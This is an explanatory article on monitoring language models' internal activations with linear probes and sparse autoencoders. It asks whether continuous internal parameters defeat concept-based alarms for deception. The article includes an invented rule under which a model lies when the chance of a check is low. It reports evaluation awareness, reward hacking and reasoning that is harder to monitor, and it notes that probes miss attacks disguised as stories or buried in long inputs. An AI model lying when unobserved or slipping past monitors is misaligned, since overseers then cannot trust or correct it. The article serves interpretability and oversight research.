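# Monitoring AI Models for Deception and Goals If They Compute with Continuous Parameters Rather Than Discrete Concepts

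## What monitors inside a language model read

A large language model computes a very large quantity of intermediate numbers between taking in text and producing it. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers mean. One use is oversight, because a developer who can read a model's internal state may notice that the model is stating something it represents as false, or pursuing a goal that its written answer doesn't mention.

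Most tools for monitoring a model's internals provisionally assume that the internal state breaks up into separate concepts, each of which can be named and, if necessary, set to trigger an alarm. But researchers have also found continuous quantities inside models, which lie along curves and surfaces. If models computed mostly with such quantities, there might be no single internal feature that an alarm for "deception" could track. How serious that would be depends on what the existing tools measure.

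### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token. This list, called the activation, is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Later layers transform the activation further to produce the output, in what is called the downstream computation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that the raw lists are opaque to human readers.

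Early on, researchers tried reading a model's individual neurons, each of which outputs one number. They found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 directions at right angles, but far more that are nearly so. These directions can represent different features with little interference as long as only a few are in use at once.

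Superposition goes together with the linear representation hypothesis, the view that each concept is one direction in activation space and its strength is the length along that direction. Sharkey and colleagues break the hypothesis into the claims that adding the vectors of several concepts gives the vector of their combination, and that scaling a vector changes the intensity of its concept.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations can be added meaningfully in an image model. They summed the model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the result was close to its activation for a picture of both. The match held statistically across ten further examples, but adding the raw pixels did not produce it. Subtraction also worked. The activation for "elephant" plus "pink ball" minus "ball" had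 a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the one for "pink elephant", where 1 means the same direction.

Results from a few pictures in one image model are little evidence for a claim about all models. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all concepts are. The success of linear tools supports the weak version, but studies of particular models have shown that the strong version is false.

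Superposition is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that ordinary, mostly fixable problems had misled the field about neurons with mixed meanings. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. The blogger thezvi collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Outsiders were euphoric, while several interpretability researchers were unimpressed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also finds neurons easier to read than earlier work assumed. Neurons selected by description generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For monitoring, the dispute mostly concerns where the directions come from. A neuron also contributes its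 output along one fixed vector, so a monitor built on neurons still measures strength along a direction.

### Months on a loop

A single direction can leave out part of how a model represents something, such as the months of the year. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists the months among the things that language models arrange in a circle. January lies next to December and February and far from June and July, because neighbouring months appear in similar contexts in the training text.

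Picture twelve points around a clock face. The face lies in a plane, and a plane is an example of a subspace: the flat set of points reachable by combining a few directions, in this case two. The rim is a manifold, a smooth curve or surface of low dimension, usually bent, on which activations lie. The angle of the hand is an intrinsic coordinate, a number that says where on the manifold an activation lies. In an idealised version, the activation for a month is

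c + r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

where c is the centre of the clock, r its radius, u and v two perpendicular directions of length one, and θ the intrinsic coordinate: 30 degrees for January, 60 for February and so on round to 360 for December.

Measuring how far such an activation lies from the centre along u alone gives r cos θ, which is zero for both March (90 degrees) and September (270 degrees). A second measurement, along v, distinguishes them. The plane also contains points that belong to no month, such as the centre of the clock, which is halfway along the straight line from January to July.

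This makes the word "linear" ambiguous. The months lie in a plane, and two weighted sums recover them, so in one sense their arrangement is linear. An early definition of the linear representation hypothesis required every feature to be one-dimensional, and Sharkey and colleagues report that later work refuted it. Goodfire acknowledges that some definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry, but uses the word only for the narrow view that each concept has one direction and that magnitude along it represents the concept's intensity. The two most common monitoring tools, the linear probe and the sparse autoencoder, start from this narrow view.

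### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy version with three neurons. The average activation on texts about cats is something like 0.8, 0 and 0.35, and the line from zero to that point serves as the cat direction. A new activation that points in much the same direction is a sign of cats.

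In practice, developers usually let an optimiser choose the weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team gathered prompts labelled as attacks or harmless, ran them through the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saved every token's activation at one middle layer. Their simplest probe takes the weighted sum for each token, averages the sums over the prompt, adds a constant, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights over 1,000 passes through the data to reduce cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when an attack gets a low score or a harmless prompt gets a high one. The weights then stay fixed, and a new prompt that scores above a set threshold can trigger a countermeasure. The model computes its activations anyway, so the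 probe adds almost no computation.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest statements 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the probe tends to score honest statements higher than lies.

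AUROC doesn't require a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but less informative about how a probe performs in deployment. Kramár and colleagues instead report error rates at a fixed threshold, which they choose by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Their results also show how badly a probe can fail on inputs unlike its training data. They trained probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The probe that simply averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in those long inputs, because a brief malicious request hardly changes the average. The probe they selected missed 3%. It uses learned attention weights to compute an average for each short window of tokens, then keeps the highest. Both probes read the same layer of the same model, but they differed in how they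 processed and combined the tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the properties its training data is labeled for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained without labels, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and firing strength, is called an SAE feature.

It has two parts. The encoder takes the activation a and computes a strength f_i for every entry i in the dictionary. Each strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in a, with negative results set to zero, so that most features stay off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction d_i by its strength and adding everything up, along with a constant vector: â = Σ f_i d_i + b. In the standard version, training minimises

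‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the features' firing. Raising λ leaves fewer features on at once, but the description then misses more of the activation. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

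The error persists even in very large SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computation used for GPT-4. A linear formula can also predict much of the error from the activation, so the SAE leaves out structure as well as noise, and a monitor that reads only SAE features misses both. Making the dictionary larger and sparser reduces the error, but in the limit each data point gets its own feature and the dictionary explains nothing.

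SAE features come out of training numbered but unnamed. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and have a language model write a short description of what they share. The description covers only those passages. Goodfire shows a curve in a real model along which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", and lists the automatic labels of the SAE features that reconstruct it. The labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", and legal party names such as "Petitioner", but none is about rhyme.

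Steering means changing an activation during a run, usually by adding or subtracting a multiple of some direction, to study or alter the model's behavior. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) turned down one refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions paired with a harmful intention rose from 48.1% to 93%.

### Monitors and audits

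A monitor automatically checks each run of a model, while an audit is an investigation of the model before or between uses. Both can use the same activations, but they have different requirements.

A monitor has to use little compute because it checks every run, and someone must decide in advance what it looks for and what score triggers an alarm. Most importantly, it needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million runs, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. One remedy is to send uncertain cases to a better monitor. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

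An auditor can use tools that are slow and produce false leads, because a person follows up the results. The tools should also find things nobody thought to look for, which is harder, and methods that don't need labels are useful for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one that translates an activation into a paragraph of English, and Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It flagged cases where the model treated the situation as a test without saying so. The team then corroborated the findings by independent methods, a step that takes too long for a monitor.

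### What developers use in 2026

The clearest case of internal monitoring in a public product is Google's Gemini. Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the deployment of probes in its user-facing versions. These probes look for misuse by reading the activations that a user's prompt produces and scoring the request, so they provide little evidence about whether the model itself is honest. Even the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories.

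Probes that monitor the model's own conduct are newer. A model is reward hacking when it games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior, and probes that detect it in real time.

Developers use several methods to examine a model before release. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic ran a linear probe on Claude Mythos Preview for awareness of being tested, and it registered such awareness between 8% and 17% of the time. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company used interpretability research alongside monitoring during training, transcript reviews and outside testing, as Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). SAEs and more direct read-outs, such as the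 Jacobian lens, also remain in use. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call SAEs a valuable tool. The Jacobian lens recovers the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Its improved version, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, is still a single linear map at each layer.

The large interpretability teams have meanwhile set less ambitious goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the Google DeepMind group would stop aiming to understand a model completely and instead do work it could test on current systems. One of his reasons was that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet.

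In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026. The team had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey attributes the urgency to the weakening of the main alternative, reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

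## Concepts and parameters: what the difference is

Developers currently monitor models for concepts that people have named, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or awareness of being tested. Whether the model's own computation uses units that match these concepts is an empirical question, and the hypothesis here is that it mostly doesn't.

A generative parameter is a continuous quantity whose value, with others, determines what the model produces. Write θ for the values of all such parameters at some layer, and c for the categories in which an observer would put the same state, such as "lie" or "honest statement". Take the output to be the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. If later layers compute with concepts, the output depends on c, and perhaps on how strongly each category is present. If they compute with parameters, it depends on θ, and c isn't among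 the inputs:

concepts: output = G(c)

parameters: output = F(θ)

The hypothesis is that most downstream computation has the form F(θ). One can test this by comparing two states in the same category that are equally strongly present but have different values of θ. They give the same scores under G, but generally not under F.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies an unusually clear case of parameters. The team gave the small open model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. A mean and a spread completely determine a bell curve. The model's activations lay along one curved line as the mean varied and along another as the spread varied. Every such list has some mean and some spread, so neither can be absent. The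 team contrast this with classes like cats, dogs and raccoons, which have no continuous path between them. They acknowledge that their results cover only numerical settings and that continuous parameters are harder to identify in ordinary language.

Concepts can also come in degrees, so continuity alone doesn't make something a parameter. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, distinguish whether a feature is present from what value it takes. Chris Olah of Anthropic gives a geometric version of a similar idea in a 2024 note, "What is a Linear Representation?". A feature with an inner geometry adds s · φ(θ) to the activation, where φ(θ) is a point on a manifold and s is the intensity. Reducing s to zero fades the feature out, while changing θ moves φ(θ) to a different point on the manifold, which has a different meaning.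 The firing strength of an SAE feature is a quantity like s, but the hypothesis is about θ.

### Four questions that get run together

Arguments about whether models are "linear" tend to mix several questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even the word "feature" is unclear in the usual definition. Olah says Anthropic's early wording conflated two properties: features being one-dimensional, and features adding and scaling like vectors. He considers the second much more important. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but much of it has to start again if features don't add and scale like vectors.

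For monitoring, it helps to ask four things about any variable in a model:

- Does it take separate values or a continuous range?
- Does it need one intrinsic coordinate or several?
- Do its values lie flat or along something curved?
- Do later layers use it, or is it merely there?

The answers are independent of one another. Suppose a model stored temperature along a straight line, with activation b + t · d, where t is the temperature and d is a fixed direction. A linear probe with weights w would output w·b + t (w·d), which changes in proportion to t unless w is at right angles to d. The probe recovers the temperature, and its designer can set a threshold at any value. Today's tools can therefore handle a continuous variable on a straight line. The names of the months are the opposite case, with twelve separate values on a curve.

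A model may arrange the months in a circle without representing anything between them. Olah suggests a test with days of the week. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that it represents a continuous variable rather than seven points that happen to form a ring.

Discrete values can also need more than one coordinate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers assigned arbitrary tokens to the nodes of a grid and gave language models sequences produced by a random walk across it. The activations fitted a surface with two intrinsic coordinates, and moving along each one controlled a separate dimension of the grid. Temperature, by contrast, is continuous but needs only one coordinate.

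People easily confuse the number of coordinates with curvature, because a curved line has one coordinate but spreads over several directions. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car rolling in a valley. The car's position is a single number, but the model's activations for it lay along a curve. A map position stored along two straight axes would have two coordinates but no curvature. Some variables need several coordinates regardless of layout. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites a transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on a hidden Markov model, a process that emits symbols as it moves between unseen states. The transformer represented the probabilities of the next symbol in a fractal pattern, and a single number can't record several independent probabilities.

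*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) reports an observation from earlier work that manifolds in language models have more curvature and more dimensions than they seem to need. Olah suspects that the extra bending helps to keep nearby values distinguishable. If so, what looks like noise around a clean circle may matter. A variable can still be read from a curved manifold. In the bell-curve experiment, Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes to tell apart nine means that lay along a curve, and accuracy was 87% in the first layer and 99% in the last.

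Being able to recover a variable with a probe doesn't show that later layers use it. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained small networks on pairs of angles. Each angle counted as 1 on one half of its circle and 0 on the other, and the network had to output 1 when exactly one of the two angles counted as 1. A probe on the inputs could recover the exact, continuous value of each angle, but the correct answer depends only on which half of its circle each angle falls in.

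Flat variables can also go unused. A model answering a grammar question might still represent a temperature mentioned in the text along a perfectly straight line, even if the temperature doesn't affect its answer. The car's curved position and both coordinates of the grid did affect outputs when researchers changed them. Establishing that a model uses a variable requires an intervention, because neither a tidy shape nor a high probe score is evidence of use.

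### Three strengths of the hypothesis

People who agree that models contain continuous quantities can disagree widely about what that implies. The division below into weak, middle and strong forms is original to this reference.

In the weak form, concepts remain the units of computation, but each has an inner geometry. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, give the example of a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a willow, and still be a tree. They searched the vision model DINOv3 for concepts with up to 16 dimensions each. Across 32,000 concepts, the average was between two and four dimensions. A list of concepts would still work quite well if this is right. It would have the same entries, each with a small map of its variations. An alarm on the entry for deception would work roughly as people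 now hope, and the position on the map would show the kind of deception.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) think even this concedes too much. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they defend the assumption behind SAEs that a model's activations are built from a stock of true directions, which they call atoms. They prove that if such a stock exists, and the inputs are varied enough, then it is essentially unique. Any smaller stock that describes the same activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. They compare this to vocabulary. Somebody who always saw a tree beside a sidewalk might coin "sidewalktree", but would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a lone tree, so the new word saves nothing.

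The theory predicts that SAEs of different sizes will find the same features, and to a fair extent they do. In tests on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while a standard method without sparsity mostly found no shared features.

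This is good evidence that the directions an SAE finds aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't distinguish between G(c) and F(θ). This is partly because an embedding is its model's final output, so there are no later layers whose behaviour could show which is right. Different sets of atoms can also rebuild the same activations. The twelve points on the clock face could be rebuilt from twelve atoms, one per month, or from three atoms at the corners of a triangle drawn around the clock. Every point on the rim is a weighted mixture of the corners, though no corner is a month. Peng and colleagues may well be right about the atoms even if later layers respond to something else.

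The middle form is that later layers use the coordinate and not the category, though the category may still be present and a probe may find it. For example, a model that writes apologies for a delivery company might represent both that a parcel is late and how many minutes late it is, but choose its wording from the minutes alone. A list of concepts would then describe the model's states correctly but would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Switching off "late" would not change the wording, and an alarm on "late" would predict the most apologetic messages only while long delays were common among late parcels.

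In the strong form of this view, categories such as "deception" are only regions that observers draw in a space of parameters, so the model contains no discrete concepts to list. Anyone who wants an alarm has to work out which combinations of parameter values count as deception, and any list of concepts they make is a list of their own definitions.

The strong form matters most clearly for the safety strategy of listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that this strategy relies on the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis and on each direction having a meaning that people can understand on its own. The essay gives the example of a counter in a program's loop, which has a definite job but matches nothing in the program's input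 or output.

The essay also borrows the idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player may move knights correctly by looking up a stored rule, but something then has to apply that rule, and if applying a rule always required another stored rule, the regress would never end. At some point the system must simply be disposed to behave correctly. Knowledge of how knights move can therefore exist in a collection of circuits and heuristics without any feature for it. This raises the same worry without depending on continuous parameters, because a tacit habit of lying would have no entry in a dictionary whether or not the model computed with them. In a later review, the essayist wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong, though a version with atoms whose meaning stays open seemed more defensible.

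### Concepts as regions

The idea that a concept is a region of a space is older than language models. Gärdenfors (2000) proposed it in *Conceptual spaces* to connect theories of the mind as symbol manipulation with theories based on neural networks. A conceptual space has quality dimensions, such as temperature, pitch or brightness. Objects are points in the space, and the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the objects are. According to Hernández Conde's summary of the general framework in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, an object falls under a concept if and only if its values on all the dimensions put it inside the concept's region.

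Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, gives time as a simple example, in which the point "now" divides the time line into two regions, "past" and "future". He proposes that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that anything between two examples of a concept is also an example. This predicts that if two objects count as red, so does any object whose colour lies between theirs. Convexity fits well with the psychology of prototypes, because if people remember one typical example of each category and assign everything else to the nearest one, the resulting regions are always convex. Hernández Conde disputes the convexity requirement, and even in Gärdenfors's own examples it depends on the choice of scale. For example, the vowels of American English form convex regions in a chart of two sound frequencies with logarithmic axes.

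Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces are closer to the weak form. Some of the dimensions he allows, such as kinship, only sort things into classes, and his regions are psychologically real because people learn them and use them to think and talk. Fel and colleagues cite him in this sense. The strong form keeps his geometry but drops the assumption that the borders between regions belong to the system under study. A person who uses the word "lie" has presumably learned roughly where lying begins, but a model that sometimes lies may contain no such border.

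### An invented rule for lying

An invented example shows how this could happen. A model faces a question to which the true answer is inconvenient. Telling the truth gains and costs nothing. If the model lies, there is a chance p that somebody checks, and a check always exposes the lie. An unchecked lie is believed and brings a gain g, while a lie that is caught costs l, with both g and l above zero. The expected gain is (1 − p)g and the expected loss is pl, so the model lies when

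(1 − p) g > p l

Adding pg to both sides gives g > p(g + l), and dividing by g + l gives

p < g / (g + l)

With g = 1 and l = 4, the model lies when p, the chance of a check, is below 0.2. With g = 4 and l = 1, it lies when p is below 0.8. At p = 0.5, it tells the truth in the first case and lies in the second, so when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, p alone is not enough to tell whether the model is lying.

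To see what the model would need to compute, take logarithms of both sides of the original inequality and rearrange:

log g − log l − logit p > 0

Here logit p is log(p / (1 − p)), a rescaled probability that is zero at p = 0.5 and runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Suppose the earlier layers estimate these three quantities from the conversation. At the last step, the model scores the possible tokens and produces the one with the highest score. If the false answer's score exceeds the true answer's by exactly log g − log l − logit p, the model follows the rule perfectly and tells a lie, although no variable took the value "lie" before it chose the token.

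The sum on the left is a margin that varies smoothly through zero, though one might call it a lie variable. With g = 1 and l = 4, it is about 0.06 at p = 0.19 and about −0.06 at p = 0.21. Those two states are nearly identical and come from the same calculation, yet an observer would call one deceptive and the other honest. A linear probe could compute the same sum at an earlier layer, but only because someone supplied labels that determined which three quantities to combine.

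The shape of the border depends on how the model stores its estimates. If it stores p and g themselves, with l fixed at 1, the border is the curve p = g / (g + 1). The model is honest at g = 1 and p = 0.52, and also at g = 9 and p = 0.92. Halfway between these points, at g = 5 and p = 0.72, the model lies because the threshold there is 0.83. No straight line can separate the honest cases from the lies, so honesty wouldn't be a natural concept in this space by the convexity criterion. If the model stores logit p, log g and log l instead, the same border is a flat plane and both regions are convex. The model behaves identically in both cases. Whether a linear probe can draw the border exactly therefore depends on whether the border is curved in the model's space, and a probe that succeeds wouldn't show that the model contains a concept of lying.

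### Whether the difference is only verbal

Any threshold on a parameter defines a concept. For example, "now" is a threshold on time that defines the past. "Lie" could likewise be the name of the region where the margin is positive, and then the dispute between concepts and parameters would only be about words.

This is right as a point about vocabulary, since an observer can always name a region. But two models can give the same answers to every question and still work differently. Suppose model A computes the margin, then sets a flag to 1 if the margin is positive and to 0 if not. Its later layers read only the flag. Model B is the one described above, which has no flag.

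We can tell A and B apart by intervening on them. Once A has set its flag, changing its estimate of p has no effect, and forcing the flag to 0 makes it honest in every situation. B has no flag, so somebody might instead try to make it honest by raising its estimate of p, say from 0.1 to 0.4. This works when g = 1 and l = 4, because the threshold is 0.2, but B still lies when g = 4 and l = 1, because the threshold is then 0.8.

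Monitoring the two models also gives different results on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose observers have only seen situations with g = 1 and l = 4, where every lie in both models has come with p below 0.2. An observer of A who has found the flag and an observer of B who defines deception as "p below 0.2" have both made no mistakes so far. If the stakes change to g = 4 and l = 1, the flag still marks every lie, because A computes it afresh each time, but the definition based on p misses every lie told with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

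Real networks differ in this way, at least very small ones. In experiments by Brandon and colleagues, networks with two hidden layers sorted each angle into its half in the first layer and did the logic afterwards, like model A. Networks with one hidden layer did both at once and performed about as well. The sorting was measurable because a small change in the angle changed the activation a lot near the border between the halves and hardly at all far from it.

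The size of the initial weights also affected how networks handled unfamiliar inputs. Networks that began with small random weights learned to ignore the irrelevant part of each input and answered correctly in a region of angles withheld from training, while networks that began with large weights failed there. Some of these networks had only four hidden units, and the task was about categories, so the results are only weak evidence of how often a language model would sort inputs into categories first.

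A and B differ by degree. If A's flag is a gradual switch, some information about the margin reaches later layers, and if B's scores depend steeply enough on the margin, B behaves much like A. We can still measure how much the token scores change when a coordinate moves within a region, and compare that with the effect of an equal move across the border. If the two effects are about equal, the border plays no part in the computation. If nearly all the change happens at the border, we can reasonably say that the model has the concept.

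## What the later layers of real models use

Researchers have so far used interventions that could distinguish model A from model B on only a few variables: weekdays, months and ages, sums of two numbers, the mean of a bell curve, the length of a line of text, and the position of an object. In most of these cases, changing the coordinate changes the output. But in the best-known case, the model doesn't do its arithmetic on the curve that researchers first noticed, and in others the model seems to sort a continuous quantity into categories before it answers.

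### Weekdays, months and base-10 sums

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports tests on questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The older GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, even though it also arranges weekdays and months in circles.

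To test whether the two larger models use a circular representation of the day, the team fitted a linear map from the activation on the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to another day's position and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day. The point's two coordinates therefore carry nearly all the information about the day that later layers use.

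The team also tried points away from any weekday, near the centre or well outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle. This is weaker evidence for a continuous variable than it looks, because they recorded only the highest-scoring day, and a model that rounded every angle to the nearest weekday would produce the same results. A test much like the one Olah suggests does support continuity, since Mistral places "very early on Monday" a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday. This shows only that the in-between positions exist, and later layers may not use them.

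*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds six and eight to get 14, as it would for any sum, and then converts 14 to February. Small networks trained only on sums that wrap around use rotations instead, comparable to turning the hand of the clock two steps on from Monday.

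They located the addition by swapping information between runs. At the last token of the question, they searched for small subspaces that hold the starting month or the number of months to add. Replacing a subspace's contents with those from another question made the model answer as if the question had named the other month or number. This worked more than 95% of the time up to the point where layer 18's neurons act. Right after them, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could instead find a subspace that holds the answer. So layer 18 combines the two inputs. Yet probes couldn't reliably detect a circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25.

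Further swaps showed that layer 18 produces the sum itself, rather than the month. When the team copied the relevant subspace from the plain sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied it from the question about six months after August into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps from months into sums gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Totals of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, even though both correspond to September. When Llama got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap often showed that it had still computed the correct sum, 30.

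Llama also uses circles to do the addition, but not the circle of months. It represents a number n by several angles, each equal to 360° × n/T, ignoring full turns, where the period T is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 14, the angle is 144° for period 10, 288° for period 5, and 0° for period 2, because 14 is even. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the addition, in groups that each handle one period. Removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%.

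The two studies are compatible. The earlier interventions worked on the word that names the day, in layers before that information reaches the end of the question. Feucht and colleagues also find a circle at that word. The circle identifies the day there, and the model then does the addition using other coordinates at another token. A monitor looking for the circle of months at the end of the question would detect nothing while the model was working out the month.

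This is mixed evidence for the hypothesis. The neurons add angles, and none of them stands for "14" or "February", but the inputs and totals are whole numbers, so they don't fill a continuous range. The evidence also covers only addition in a single model. The team had to amplify the number angles tenfold to steer the answers, which suggests that other components also contribute.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

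The clearest case of a model computing with a quantity comes from a production system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how it breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The tokens don't indicate their length, so the model has to estimate how many characters the current line holds, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word still fits.

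The team averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, and within those six dimensions the averages traced a single twisting curve. As with the means of the bell curves, a linear probe can still recover the count, explaining 98.5% of its variance.

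Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. In one test sentence, the current line held 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The team replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, only in those six dimensions, and this was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Erasing the six dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

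Haiku compares the count with the line width using attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a "query" and each earlier token's activation by another to get a "key". It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Here, the current token's activation encodes the count, and the previous line break's activation encodes the line width.

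A clock face again gives a simplified version. Suppose that the count i sits at angle αi and the width k at angle αk, both at distance one from the centre, and that α is small enough for the whole range to fit on the face. If the head's matrices turn the hand for the count forward by αε, the dot product of query and key is

cos(α(k − i − ε))

The head attends most strongly to the previous line break when k = i + ε, which means that the line is ε characters short of full. Later components can use that attention to detect that the edge is near. The same head works for every line width. If the model stored each quantity along a single direction, the head could only multiply the two, and the product i × k grows with either number without peaking when they are close. The bend in the curve is therefore part of how the comparison works. Olah's suspicion that extra bending keeps neighbouring values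 distinguishable also fits this case, since the model has to separate 150 counts without making some of its activations enormous.

The real heads behave much like the simplified one. The vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the transformation and almost 1 at the matching offset afterwards. Haiku uses several of these heads, each with its own ε. One head's output doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the outputs of three heads together form a curve on which each distance has a different position.

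In the last stage, the model represents the room left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary computed from averages predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

Up to this stage, several layers build up a quantity, compare it with another and pass on the difference. This computation has the form F(θ), and it's hard to interpret it any other way. It's less clear what the later layers do with the difference. The team had also traced the computation with dictionary features, and one late feature became active only if the next word would overrun the line. In the test sentence, it influenced the prediction more than any other feature. It looks like model A's flag, but tracing describes every activation in terms of features that switch on and off,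 so it would produce something like a flag even if the final layers responded to a smooth margin.

### Steering along a curve and across it

If later layers use an activation's position on a curve, moving the activation along the curve should change the output smoothly, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve should produce odd output. Researchers at Goodfire have tested this in two studies.

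In the experiment with lists of numbers, Sarfati and colleagues took Llama-3.2-1B's last-layer activations for lists with a mean of 300 and for lists with a mean of 700, all with a spread of 100. They subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector,

s = x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀

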